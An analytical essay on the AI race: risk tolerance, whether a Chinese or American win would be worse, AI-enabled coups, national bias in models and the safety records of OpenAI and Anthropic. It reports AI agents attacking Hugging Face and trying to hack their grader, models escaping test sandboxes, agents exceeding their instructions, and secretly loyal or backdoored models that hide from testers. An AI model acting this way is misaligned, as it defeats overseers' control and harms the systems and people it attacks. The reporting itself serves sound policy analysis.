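This difference also gives some reason for hope. AI systems might help their designers make them safe, which a bomb could not do. AI developers can also practice on weaker models, whereas the physicists had only one first test.

Physicists could also solve the ignition problem on paper. They knew which reactions could occur and how hot objects lose energy, so they could replace every unknown quantity with its worst plausible value and check whether the atmosphere would still not ignite. Nobody can do this for superintelligence, because there is no accepted theory of which goals training will produce, and assuming the worst about those goals simply means that everyone dies. The current figures of 10 percent or more are personal judgments,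 which Bethe would not have accepted as an answer.

Even good physicists make mistakes, so nobody should have taken a figure like one in three million literally. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release about as much energy as six million tons of TNT. It released as much as 15 million tons, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. The chance of a similar error in the ignition calculations was surely greater than one in three million, although an error would also have had to exceed the safety margin to cause a catastrophe. The physicists were right to check the danger and probably right to go ahead. But their case supports proceeding when experts can show that a catastrophe is close to impossible, and AI developers have not shown that.

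Finally, the bomb belonged to governments rather than private firms. Companies such as DuPont built factories for the Manhattan Project, but they worked for the army, had no other customers and could not decide to build a bigger bomb. Two governments controlled nearly all the world's nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War, so an agreement between them could cover most of the danger. An agreement on AI would also have to bind competing companies, which, unlike weapons laboratories, would lose money with every month of delay.

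Government ownership would remove some of that pressure, but the Manhattan Project shows that it does not guarantee restraint. The American government had complete control of the project when it learned in late 1944 that Germany was not building a bomb, and it did not slow down.

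## Assessments of rival governments: how much worse one winner would be

An American official deciding whether to race needs some idea of how bad a Chinese victory would be. In the simple expected-value model, the acceptable extinction risk rose from 8 to 66 percent as *r*, the value of a rival-led future, fell. Most people who want the United States to win take a low *r* for granted. A few writers have tried to compare a future led by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) with one led by Washington. None puts a number on the difference, but their essays and readers' replies cover much of what an estimate would need.

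### Three comparisons

An Australian writer who favors the United States wanted to check that this preference didn't come only from having more American friends than Chinese ones. In an essay, the writer considers how well people would live in a CCP-led future, how close that future would come to the best one possible, and whether a Chinese lead would make AI takeover or war more likely.

The essay is fairly mild about daily life under a Chinese victory. The writer calls the persecution of Uyghurs and Tibetans tragic, but expects it to weigh little in a future of trillions of people. A party that nobody could overthrow might tolerate more dissent, and a superintelligent planner might avoid blunders like Mao's Great Leap Forward. The writer concedes that entrenched dictatorships have rarely relaxed, and that anyone who values rights for their own sake should judge such a future more harshly.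 The essay still favors the American side, because one-party rule would probably stifle moral progress and a Chinese lead would make AI takeover more likely. On this view, *r* could be high if it measures only how well people live, but very low if it also accounts for lost moral progress.

A commenter who was torn, but leaned slightly toward a CCP-led future, replied that the West produced the moral ideas the Australian admires but also has far more people who believe that sinners deserve eternal torment. A ruler with that belief, the commenter argued, could create a future worse than extinction. A researcher answered with a survey in which about 16 to 19 percent of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed extreme, eternal punishment, compared with 10 to 14 percent of Americans. The survey excluded almost two-thirds of its 2,980 responses, mostly for carelessness, so the gap between the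 countries is less informative than the fact that neither figure is close to zero.

A second essay, from June 2026, reaches a different conclusion. Its author, a citizen of an American ally, began by thinking that a party obsessed with keeping power would see superintelligence as a threat to that power. The author asks which country is more willing to slow down, would stop a dangerous system sooner, builds and uses AI more responsibly, and would share the proceeds. The author judges China more willing to slow down and American companies better on safety work, and finds little to admire in either government's use of AI. Overall, the author slightly prefers American leadership but doubts that a Chinese victory would be much worse.

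One reader asked why the essay said so little about the CCP using AI to enforce loyalty and ideological conformity, perhaps more effectively than human officials can. The author admitted being vague about this. The gap is serious because permanent enforcement of that kind is what people most fear from a Chinese victory.

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* ("USG" is the US government), Tomás B. (2025), a citizen of neither country, asked what life under each government's AGI would be like for a foreigner. Tomás B. assumed for the sake of argument that each AGI would serve its own country's national interest. Tomás B. gave no detailed criteria, writing only that the answer is not obvious and that the CCP easily wins the comparison if the intelligence of the governing class matters.

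The highest-scoring reply, by Erich Grunewald, defended American development but also argued that hardly anyone ever gets to choose between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. A more realistic choice is between an American AGI that China matches 6 to 12 months later and one that China matches 3 to 6 months later. Suppose halving the lead raised China's chance of dominating the future by five percentage points, and *r* were 0.5. The expected loss would be 2.5 percent of the value of an American-led future, about as bad as adding 2.5 percentage points of extinction risk. Even someone who dreads a Chinese victory should therefore ask how much a given policy changes the odds of one.

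### Using AI badly and losing control of it

People who say that China must not win may mean that the CCP would do worse things with an obedient AI, or that China would be more likely to build an AI that obeys nobody. One participant in an online discussion had heard the same people give different reasons at different times, apparently depending on which would persuade the listener.

Another participant attributed perhaps two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese victory to a higher risk of AI takeover and three-fifths to a worse future if people stayed in control. In an invented example, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the United States wins and 20 percent if China does. The extra 10 percentage points lower the expected value by 0.10 on a scale where a safe American-led future is worth 1. If that is two-fifths of the harm, bad use of AI must account for another 0.15, which makes *r*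 about 0.81. Someone who accepted those figures would think a Chinese victory clearly worse than an American one, but nowhere near as bad as extinction.

The participant added that if China won, the race would probably have been close, and a close race makes everyone careless. Some of the two-fifths is therefore due to the race rather than to Chinese leadership.

Separating the two harms also helps with policy. If American researchers taught Chinese developers how to align their systems, China would be less likely to lose control of its AI, and the CCP would be more likely to get an AI that obeys it. Provided the help did not change who won, it would be worth giving as long as CCP rule is better than extinction (*r* is above zero), because a CCP-led future would replace a catastrophe.

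The evidence is mixed on whether China would be more likely to lose control of advanced AI. In the discussion of *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Jackson Wagner asked where China's counterparts to METR, MIRI and the British and American government testers were, and whether anyone had resigned from a Chinese laboratory in protest over safety. Another commenter cited a 2024 report by the consultancy Concordia AI, which counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety and 11 main research groups, and noted that Beijing had signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. China has a safety field, though it is smaller and less focused on superintelligence.

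Secrecy is a stronger reason for concern. Grunewald pointed to the CCP's suppression of information about the origins of Covid, and expected the world to learn less about accidents and reckless decisions in Chinese AI projects. An American engineer who finds that a model is deceiving its testers can go to a newspaper, but a Chinese engineer would have to tell the party privately and might keep quiet for fear of seeming a troublemaker, much as people did in the Soviet system that produced Chernobyl.

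One commenter argued that autocrats fear any opposition and so might put tighter limits on an AI system that could become an opponent. The CCP could also order its companies to stop competing with one another, which no American president can easily do. But a government that wants to stay in control may not know how, since even a party official in every laboratory would be little help against a system that behaved well whenever anyone was watching.

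Tests of current models do not settle the matter. In Anthropic's account, American government tests found an enormous gap between American and Chinese models in resisting malicious requests. Commenters on Tomás B.'s post discussed a Cisco test in which DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts, but OpenAI's GPT-4o also failed to block 86 percent of them and Meta's Llama 3.1 failed to block 96 percent. The June essayist looked for evidence that training models to censor themselves makes them better liars and found none. In one comparison, the Chinese model GLM-5 deceived in 14.5 percent of cases, while two open models from OpenAI did so in 47 and 59 percent.

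### The case for democratic leadership

The strongest reason to prefer a democratic winner is that other people can stop its leaders. Grunewald lists voters, courts, a free press and independent nonprofits, any of which might obstruct someone who tried to use early AGI to concentrate power. China has some equivalents, such as rival factions within the party, but they all operate inside one organization.

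Elections also give a country several chances to change course before anything becomes permanent. Wagner suggests that if AI put most Americans out of work, voters might replace their leaders with people who would share the wealth, even if that meant abandoning much of what the country now calls capitalism. China changed course to a comparable degree, but only after Mao died, and lock-in would remove even the chance for change that comes with a leader's death.

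The Australian essayist puts most weight on moral progress. Over the past few centuries people have come to care more about peasants, women, minorities and animals, and the essayist believes most of this change began in the West, where dissenters could argue with authority. If future generations discover that people today are badly wrong about something, such as how to treat digital minds, they will need to be free to say so. The same concern leads William MacAskill to care about the quality of the future as well as humanity's survival. The argument supports open societies in general, and it would count against an American government that used AI to silence its critics.

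The argument is also about institutions rather than culture. Taiwan shares much of mainland China's heritage but has free elections and a lively civil society. One commenter cited a 2011 study by the political scientist Christian Welzel, which compared survey responses from 87 countries on support for personal autonomy, gender equality and free expression. The difference between Asia and the West disappeared once Welzel accounted for education and access to knowledge.

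The CCP's record at home is good reason to fear what it would do with more power. It has interned Uyghurs on a vast scale, broken the democracy movement in Hong Kong, and confined tens of millions of people to their homes during the pandemic. Under the one-child policy, officials forced women to undergo abortions and sterilizations. Yet local officials could choose not to enforce the policy strictly, and in the late 1980s families with three or four children were still normal in some provinces. A government with AI in every clinic and village office would not have to depend on local officials, so the same policies may be more repressive in future than they were in the past.

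### Doubts about an American victory

The model gives an American-led future a value of 1 only to set the scale, and that future could also turn out badly. One commenter, who grew up in Hong Kong and now lives in Britain, points out that a small chance of failure adds up over time. If American democracy had a 99 percent chance of surviving each presidential term, it would have a 78 percent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 percent chance of lasting 459 terms, or roughly 1,800 years. To last millions of years, a winner would need to be far more stable than any democracy has yet proved to be.

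Some writers think the failure has already begun, and say they would trust neither Donald Trump nor Xi Jinping with a superintelligence. Others reply that one should not judge a state by whoever is in office if it changes its government regularly. That reply is fair if superintelligence is decades away, but the person in office could matter more than the constitution if it arrives before the next presidential election.

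America's use of force abroad worries people who are not its citizens. The United States keeps more than 700 overseas bases and spends about 3.4 percent of its national income on its military, while China has one acknowledged overseas base, in Djibouti, and spends about 1.7 percent. Since China's last major war, its 1979 invasion of Vietnam, the United States has invaded Iraq, Afghanistan and other countries.

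These comparisons are weaker evidence about the future than they seem. Until recently China lacked the navy to fight far from home, and a country waiting until it is stronger looks just like a peaceful one. The United States took over Spain's colonies only a few years after 1895, when a European could have dismissed it as a distant country with hardly any army. China also threatens to take Taiwan by force. Its restraint so far is some evidence of its aims, but little evidence of how it would behave with a decisive strategic advantage.

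A critic of American fears about China distinguishes several things that "losing" could mean. China might conquer or control other countries, grow so rich and admired that others copied its system, or make its own government impossible to overthrow. The last would be terrible for many Chinese people but would leave Americans and Australians about as free as before. Politicians who say freedom would not survive a Chinese victory are usually describing conquest, which requires China to have both the ability and the desire to rule the world. Someone who expects only the milder outcomes should use a much higher *r*.

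### How outsiders and Chinese writers see it

The June essayist cites a Gallup poll in which more people worldwide disapproved than approved of each country's leadership. A commenter on Tomás B.'s post thought that calls for a Manhattan Project for AI sounded like calls for global domination. Another, a Russian emigrant, noticed that Anthropic had refused to let its AI be used for mass *domestic* surveillance, and asked about people outside the United States. Several Americans replied that foreigners should mind American surveillance less.

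Foreigners may also have reason to fear American ideals. A participant in the same discussion imagined a Chinese AI that thought Confucianism was good for China and left other countries to ways it considered inferior, and an American AI that thought democracy was good for everyone and could not leave the Taliban alone. The participant preferred American values, but thought that people who consider their values universal are more likely to end up ruling the world. Bryan Caplan's argument that tyranny is most likely to last when no independent countries remain lends this worry some support.

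Chinese writers in these debates tend to complain that Westerners leave out what China has achieved. In the late 1970s, income per person in China was a fraction of the average in sub-Saharan Africa. The CCP has since presided over one of the fastest reductions in poverty in history, and China has eliminated malaria, which India has not. An educated Chinese reader could accept everything critics say about Xinjiang and still wonder why decades of growth count for so little. South Korea and Taiwan also grew very quickly, first under dictators and then under elected governments, so China's achievement does not show that it needed one-party rule.

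The writer from Hong Kong had friends and relatives on both sides of the protests there and refuses to pick a winner without knowing whether the AI would follow a constitution or a person, who would hold office during the transition, and whether the winner would look after foreigners. People who post in English about AI safety are a tiny and unusual sample of Chinese opinion, but officials in Beijing would have the same questions. Dario Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", which to those officials would mean a permanent version of the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power. If they value an American-led future as little as Washington values a Chinese-led one, then under the model both governments should accept a great deal of risk.

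### A coup inside the winning country

America as a whole might not control an American superintelligence. One commenter on *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* suggested that it might instead follow the Trump administration, the Constitution, the leaders of Google or OpenAI, or the general opinion of the English-language internet. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in a country, including an established democracy.

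Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to the country's institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Military robots that obeyed one person would remove that safeguard. A president might insist, as commander in chief, that the robots follow presidential orders, and in a crisis the army might deploy them before anyone had decided how they should respond to illegal orders. The robots would not need to replace the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

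The loyalty could also be secret. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with AI systems. The executive tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, and each generation passes the loyalty on to its successor. Years later, the company supplies the AI for the country's drones and tanks. The army tests it carefully, but the AI helps hide its own loyalty, and only the company's employees have AI good enough to detect it. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until a particular signal appears, though today's versions are crude and would be hard to insert unnoticed.

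A group with sole access to the most capable AI systems might not need AI inside the army to seize power. It could use those systems to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a political takeover. Forethought expects access to narrow as training costs rise, AI speeds up its own development and governments merge projects for security.

In the discussion of Tomás B.'s question, one skeptic doubted that a company could find enough capable researchers who would join a plot so plainly illegal and dangerous and trust one another to keep quiet. The skeptic found a lone chief executive with a hidden back door more believable. An opponent replied that the researchers could be AI systems. The skeptic's objection is reassuring only while companies need human researchers, and they may not need them for very long.

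Solving alignment would not remove this danger, because an AI can be aligned to one person as easily as to a nation. If alignment failed, a usurper might rule only until the AI took over. If the country leading in AI had gained a decisive strategic advantage, whoever seized that country could then seize the world. Forethought notes that the United States currently leads.

The risk of a coup therefore reduces the value of winning. If a usurper in Washington would rule as badly as the CCP, a one-in-four chance of a coup would cut the expected benefit of an American victory by a quarter. Racing may make a coup more likely, because it encourages armies to deploy AI quickly and governments to combine development into one project. Forethought recommends that governments avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks, buy military AI from several suppliers, and let no one person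 command enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that independent auditors check models for hidden loyalties. Avoiding a single project conflicts with some safety plans, because one national project would be easier to slow down and protect from spies, though also easier for one person to capture.

### Whether AI models share their country's politics

Senator Ted Cruz has said that AI will reflect the winning nation's values. Researchers can test a version of this claim by comparing American and Chinese language models, but the results depend on the questions they ask.

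In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more errors. The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests censorship rather than a general lack of skill. The comparison is observational, so it cannot prove that regulation caused the difference, though the Chinese government does require domestic models to embody socialist values.

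Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and scored how favorable each description was. Models from China, Russia, Arabic-speaking countries and the West showed different leanings. Nationality explained only part of the variation, since American models differed from one another over progressive values, and Chinese models differed according to whether they were aimed at users at home or abroad.

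*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that ten Chinese and ten American models all answered questions about everyday ethics more like Americans than like Chinese people. The study gave each model two questionnaires, one about moral principles and one about whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and corporal punishment can be justified. It repeated each questionnaire 20 times and compared the answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people. On the second questionnaire, being made in China offset only about a tenth of the models' tendency to answer like Americans. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model it was from China, also made little difference. Haslett and colleagues suspect that English-language training data and standard methods of making models harmless are responsible. They left out questions about political regimes because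 the survey data lacked Chinese answers to them, so the study provides little evidence about the models' attitudes to democracy.

After a model's initial training, developers can still shift which countries it favors. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven pairs of small models, each a raw version trained on text and the finished chatbot. They gave the models 79 scenarios in which two countries clash, for example when one shoots down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and names to cancel out other preferences. The raw version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China, while the chatbot favored it by odds of about 18 to 1.

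In six of the seven pairs, the finished model had moved in the direction one would expect from its developer's home country. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, one time in eight, but the result looks stronger when Bladon and Bent account for the size of each shift. Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly favoring China. The study is better evidence that a developer can give a model a national bias than that developers usually do.

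The largest test, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), sent requests for help in gaining or removing power to 12 American and 12 Chinese models and collected 495,936 responses. Some versions of the requests differed only in the nationalities of the user and of the person or group affected. Models from both countries were slightly more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others. The bias did not depend on where the developer was based, and in a direct comparison of the American and Chinese sides, refusal rates differed by less than two percentage points.

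Their results are also relevant to coups. The models refused 14 percent of requests to take power from an individual and 41 percent of requests to take it from a whole society, so they still gave some help with more than half of the requests targeting a whole society. The requests named no illegal methods, so the results do not show that the models would assist an armed uprising. They do suggest that it is not yet safe to rely on AI systems to refuse to take part in a coup, as soldiers might.

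These studies provide little evidence about superintelligence. When a model rates divorce as justifiable, it is giving an answer that training made likely, and the same training could leave a far more capable system with goals that no questionnaire would detect. If developers learn to control such a system, its instructions will matter more than its opinions. A Chinese model could hold American views on corporal punishment and still run the surveillance cameras in Xinjiang. A US president who had decided not to leave office could likewise direct an American model that criticizes the US government.

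## The record of the companies: does it matter which developer leads?

The first people to instruct a superintelligence would probably work for a company. If the United States leads, that company is likely to be Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and its habits could affect whether anyone can control the system. Many people in the industry think the most careful developer should lead. A company with the best models can withhold one that looks dangerous, and rivals and lawmakers give more attention to its standards than to those of a company in fifth place.

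OpenAI and Anthropic both grew out of the argument that a careful developer should lead, and each added another competitor to the race. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit that December. In 2021 a group left OpenAI to start Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the more responsible company, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

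### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would vary, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

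In *Racing to the Precipice*'s terms, a developer that would rather help a safe rival than beat it has an enmity close to zero. If two such developers knew each other's capabilities, neither would have a reason to cut precautions. The promise would therefore remove much of the danger of a race if companies kept it and their rivals believed it.

OpenAI still had the clause on its website in June 2026, but other commitments have changed. OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* had cited the clause as one way the company kept its incentives sound. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that the 2024 version of the mission dropped any mention of safety and nearly everything else except the aim that AGI should benefit all of humanity. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links the removal of "safely" to OpenAI's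 restructuring as a for-profit company.

Altman's newer statement, *Our principles* (2026), leaves out the promise to stand aside. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. This is broader than the charter clause, since it could apply whoever was ahead, but weaker, because OpenAI would not have to give up its own project.

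The promise stands, but OpenAI could easily avoid it, because the charter gives nobody else the right to decide whether a rival shares its values, is close to AGI and will get there first. In September 2026, Karpf wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race. Two months later, Paul Christiano estimated about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down. Someone could reasonably argue that these conditions were close to being met, yet the two companies went on competing. When the lead is small and keeps changing hands, each company can tell itself that it will finish first.

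### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's strategy is to make rivals safer by example. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that the phrase means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them, and its reputation puts pressure on companies that don't. For example, when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

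Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing its rivals into both. Mowshowitz likes this way of recruiting rivals but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence, so getting everyone to match them does too little to make up for getting everyone to hurry. Amodei also concedes, in a footnote, that a company can set an example without being in front. If so, the strategy supports having a careful company among the leaders much more strongly than it supports that company racing for first place.

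Access for outside evaluators is a recent test of Amodei's theory. In September 2026, Anthropic promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar arrangement with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. This is what the theory predicts, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its agents had attacked outside companies that summer, and the White House was urging similar steps. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman had also supported independent auditors in a September reply to Amodei. Anthropic's example probably helped, though nobody can say how much.

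### Why Amodei decided to slow down

When people first called for a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares aligning the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world and were capable of little deception or hacking. Current models can do all three, so researchers would now have something to study during a slowdown.

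Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI startup Hugging Face. The agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

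The September essay proposes three steps. First, each leading company would have embedded evaluators, who would report incidents and check whether the company kept its safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid them to coordinate. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk.

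Part 2, published on November 30, sets out five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance with the federal law alone to protect companies from lawsuits.

His speed limit would bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve later models for perhaps the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen that period. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own, as an experiment.

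Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary version almost worthless. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, less than a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days it wants the law to require. Häggström assumes that AI will pass beyond human control after six more generations of models, so the voluntary waits would give everyone only 84 more days of life. The legally required waits would add 12 to 18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei says would make such a difference. Six generations is only a guess, and Häggström thinks it may be far too many.

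### Whether Anthropic's commitments fit together

In a single sentence of Part 2, Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and that if Anthropic came to believe it was impossible to build AI safely, "we would stop".

If nobody can build superintelligence safely, an authoritarian state can't either. Anthropic could consistently stop its own work and still support export controls, treaties or even threats to keep such a state from trying. People who think nobody can win the race already hold both positions.

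Amodei's condition for stopping does not cover cases where safety is possible but unlikely. Suppose researchers need three years to learn how to align superintelligence, but companies will build it in one. Nobody will build it safely, yet the condition does not apply because doing so is possible. Anthropic may already be in a similar position, since Evan Hubinger, who works there, says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

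Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge that fitted this case better, to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks. According to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. Outsiders could at least have looked for evidence that Anthropic was failing to control its models, but they cannot check whether Amodei still believes that safe AI is possible.

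The first commitment, about authoritarian states, explains less of Anthropic's conduct than it seems to. Anthropic has delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. In November 2026 Chinese models were up to nine months behind, and six weeks is about 15 percent of a nine-month lead. It is almost half of the lead over an American rival three months behind. Amodei himself calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

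Häggström writes that Amodei won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. On these figures, the competitors that matter most are American, so a federal law binding them all would remove much of Anthropic's reason for waiting only 14 days, even if China did nothing. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei similarly argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

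### Leaving or staying

Jacob Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He moved to Anthropic in 2026 because he considered it more cautious, then resigned that September. In his resignation posts, he says that many people at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, he says, but they believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they must build advanced AI first. He calls this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. If Coxon is right, understanding the danger does not necessarily slow a company down, and may even lead its staff to hurry.

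He does not think racing is inevitable. He thinks incidents like the attack on Hugging Face have made agreements between American companies more likely, though preventing a global race might require a step as drastic as a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

Neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press, whose report Fortune carried. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger and said Anthropic was "trying its best". Anthropic had recently said it would put safety before speed when the two conflict.

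Coxon was one of many. Smith lists Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic earlier in 2026. These departures are good evidence that some people with inside knowledge are frightened, but they are a poor basis for ranking the companies, because people resign over safety only at companies that have hired people who care about it. A developer with no such resignations may have fewer worried employees.

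In October Yoshua Bengio urged people who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. The case for staying is that someone less careful would take the job, while the case for leaving is that a company needs skilled people to race and that a public departure can warn everyone else. Coxon's departure did: his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Amodei's first essay came out within days, and Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the former head of Google DeepMind, quickly agreed with it. But earlier resignations had drawn far less attention, and Smith could not say why this one was different, so an employee deciding whether to quit could not count on the same response.

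Max Tegmark sees a wider split among people who work on AI safety. One camp wants to race to superintelligence safely, usually because its members think someone will build it anyway, while the other doesn't want anyone to race to it. People from both camps, including Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but they divided over a 2025 statement in favor of prohibiting superintelligence. Tegmark says that he invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 statement and that none did. But he does not think a person's employer determines which camp they belong to, since someone at one of the top companies told him he would have signed if he hadn't feared for his career.

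In Tegmark's account, the first camp tends to favor voluntary commitments, while the second wants binding standards like those for medicines. Amodei now fits the description of the first camp less well because he is asking for binding law. He still intends to build superintelligence, so he and Tegmark disagree about whether present methods can make it safe enough to attempt.

### Who checks the companies

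Karpf, who has studied the manifestos of technology executives for years, grants that Amodei means what he writes but argues that Amodei puts his business first. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling Anthropic's shares to the public. He also thinks that each of Amodei's proposals benefits Anthropic.

Karpf's most detailed criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who do similar work for a fifth of that will eventually apply for those jobs, and that evaluators who earn as much will depend on the same investors as the company. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that was supposed to check Enron's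 books. Amodei gives METR as an example of an evaluator, but a critic Karpf quotes says Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

Karpf wrote before Part 2 came out, and Part 2 answers some of this by calling for a law that requires evaluators. OpenAI's rules for its own assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which could help if they keep assessors from going straight to jobs at the company. But until a law passes, either company could dismiss its evaluators. The charge that Amodei supports only rules that help Anthropic is less convincing now, because he supports stricter state laws and full liability, which would expose Anthropic to more rules and more lawsuits.

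A company's board could also stop it from taking reckless risks. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard from October 2026, examines OpenAI's conduct in the year since its agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A nonprofit foundation controls the company, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors, all except Christiano, who joined in September, and one other, also sit on the company's board. The scorecard concludes that OpenAI has met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control but not its intent. If the foundation had to decide whether to halt a profitable project for humanity's sake, most of the people voting would also have duties to the company's investors.

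### What slowing down has cost

Both companies have given up some speed. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused its most advanced training in the summer after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment. The halt lasted two weeks, and OpenAI stopped again in September after finding that agents sent to search federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, adds that OpenAI expected to pause again as new problems appeared.

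Anthropic's six-week delay, from November to January, is meant to improve alignment and protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei says no security incident prompted the delay. If the first serious failure could be fatal, precautions matter more than any response afterward, and Anthropic did better on precautions. But OpenAI twice halted training already under way, which might surprise people who regard it as the reckless company.

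The companies' decisions about going public don't match their reputations either. *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* (Curry, 2026) reports that OpenAI ruled out a share sale in 2026 because of safety concerns. Anthropic went ahead with its share sale in November. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent on the morning Amodei announced the training delay. One morning's trading proves little, but investors did not panic over the six-week delay.

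OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and argues that companies need shared rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They proposed that all leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise them only when safeguards are ready. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

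These pauses lasted weeks, and they show that a leading company can stop briefly without losing its place. Neither company has had to choose whether to stop for a year while a rival overtook it, so we don't know whether either would.

### How the companies' systems behave

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, within about a week of each other, that their models had escaped from test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. Fortune reported that both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring and safeguards. The similar failures suggest that neither company is much more careful than the other, since a much more careful developer's models might be expected to behave better.

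Amodei says Anthropic's incidents were less severe than the attack on Hugging Face. They may have been, but he runs one of the companies being compared. Counting disclosed incidents would not show which company is safer either, because a developer that watches its models closely will find more to disclose.

In the Hugging Face attack, the agents tried to hack their grader, which suggests that they were pursuing a high score instead of what their users wanted. A model that never cheats in tests may have learned either to work honestly or to recognize when it is being tested. The second explanation becomes more plausible as models become more capable, so good test results are less reassuring for a superintelligence than for a simple coding assistant.

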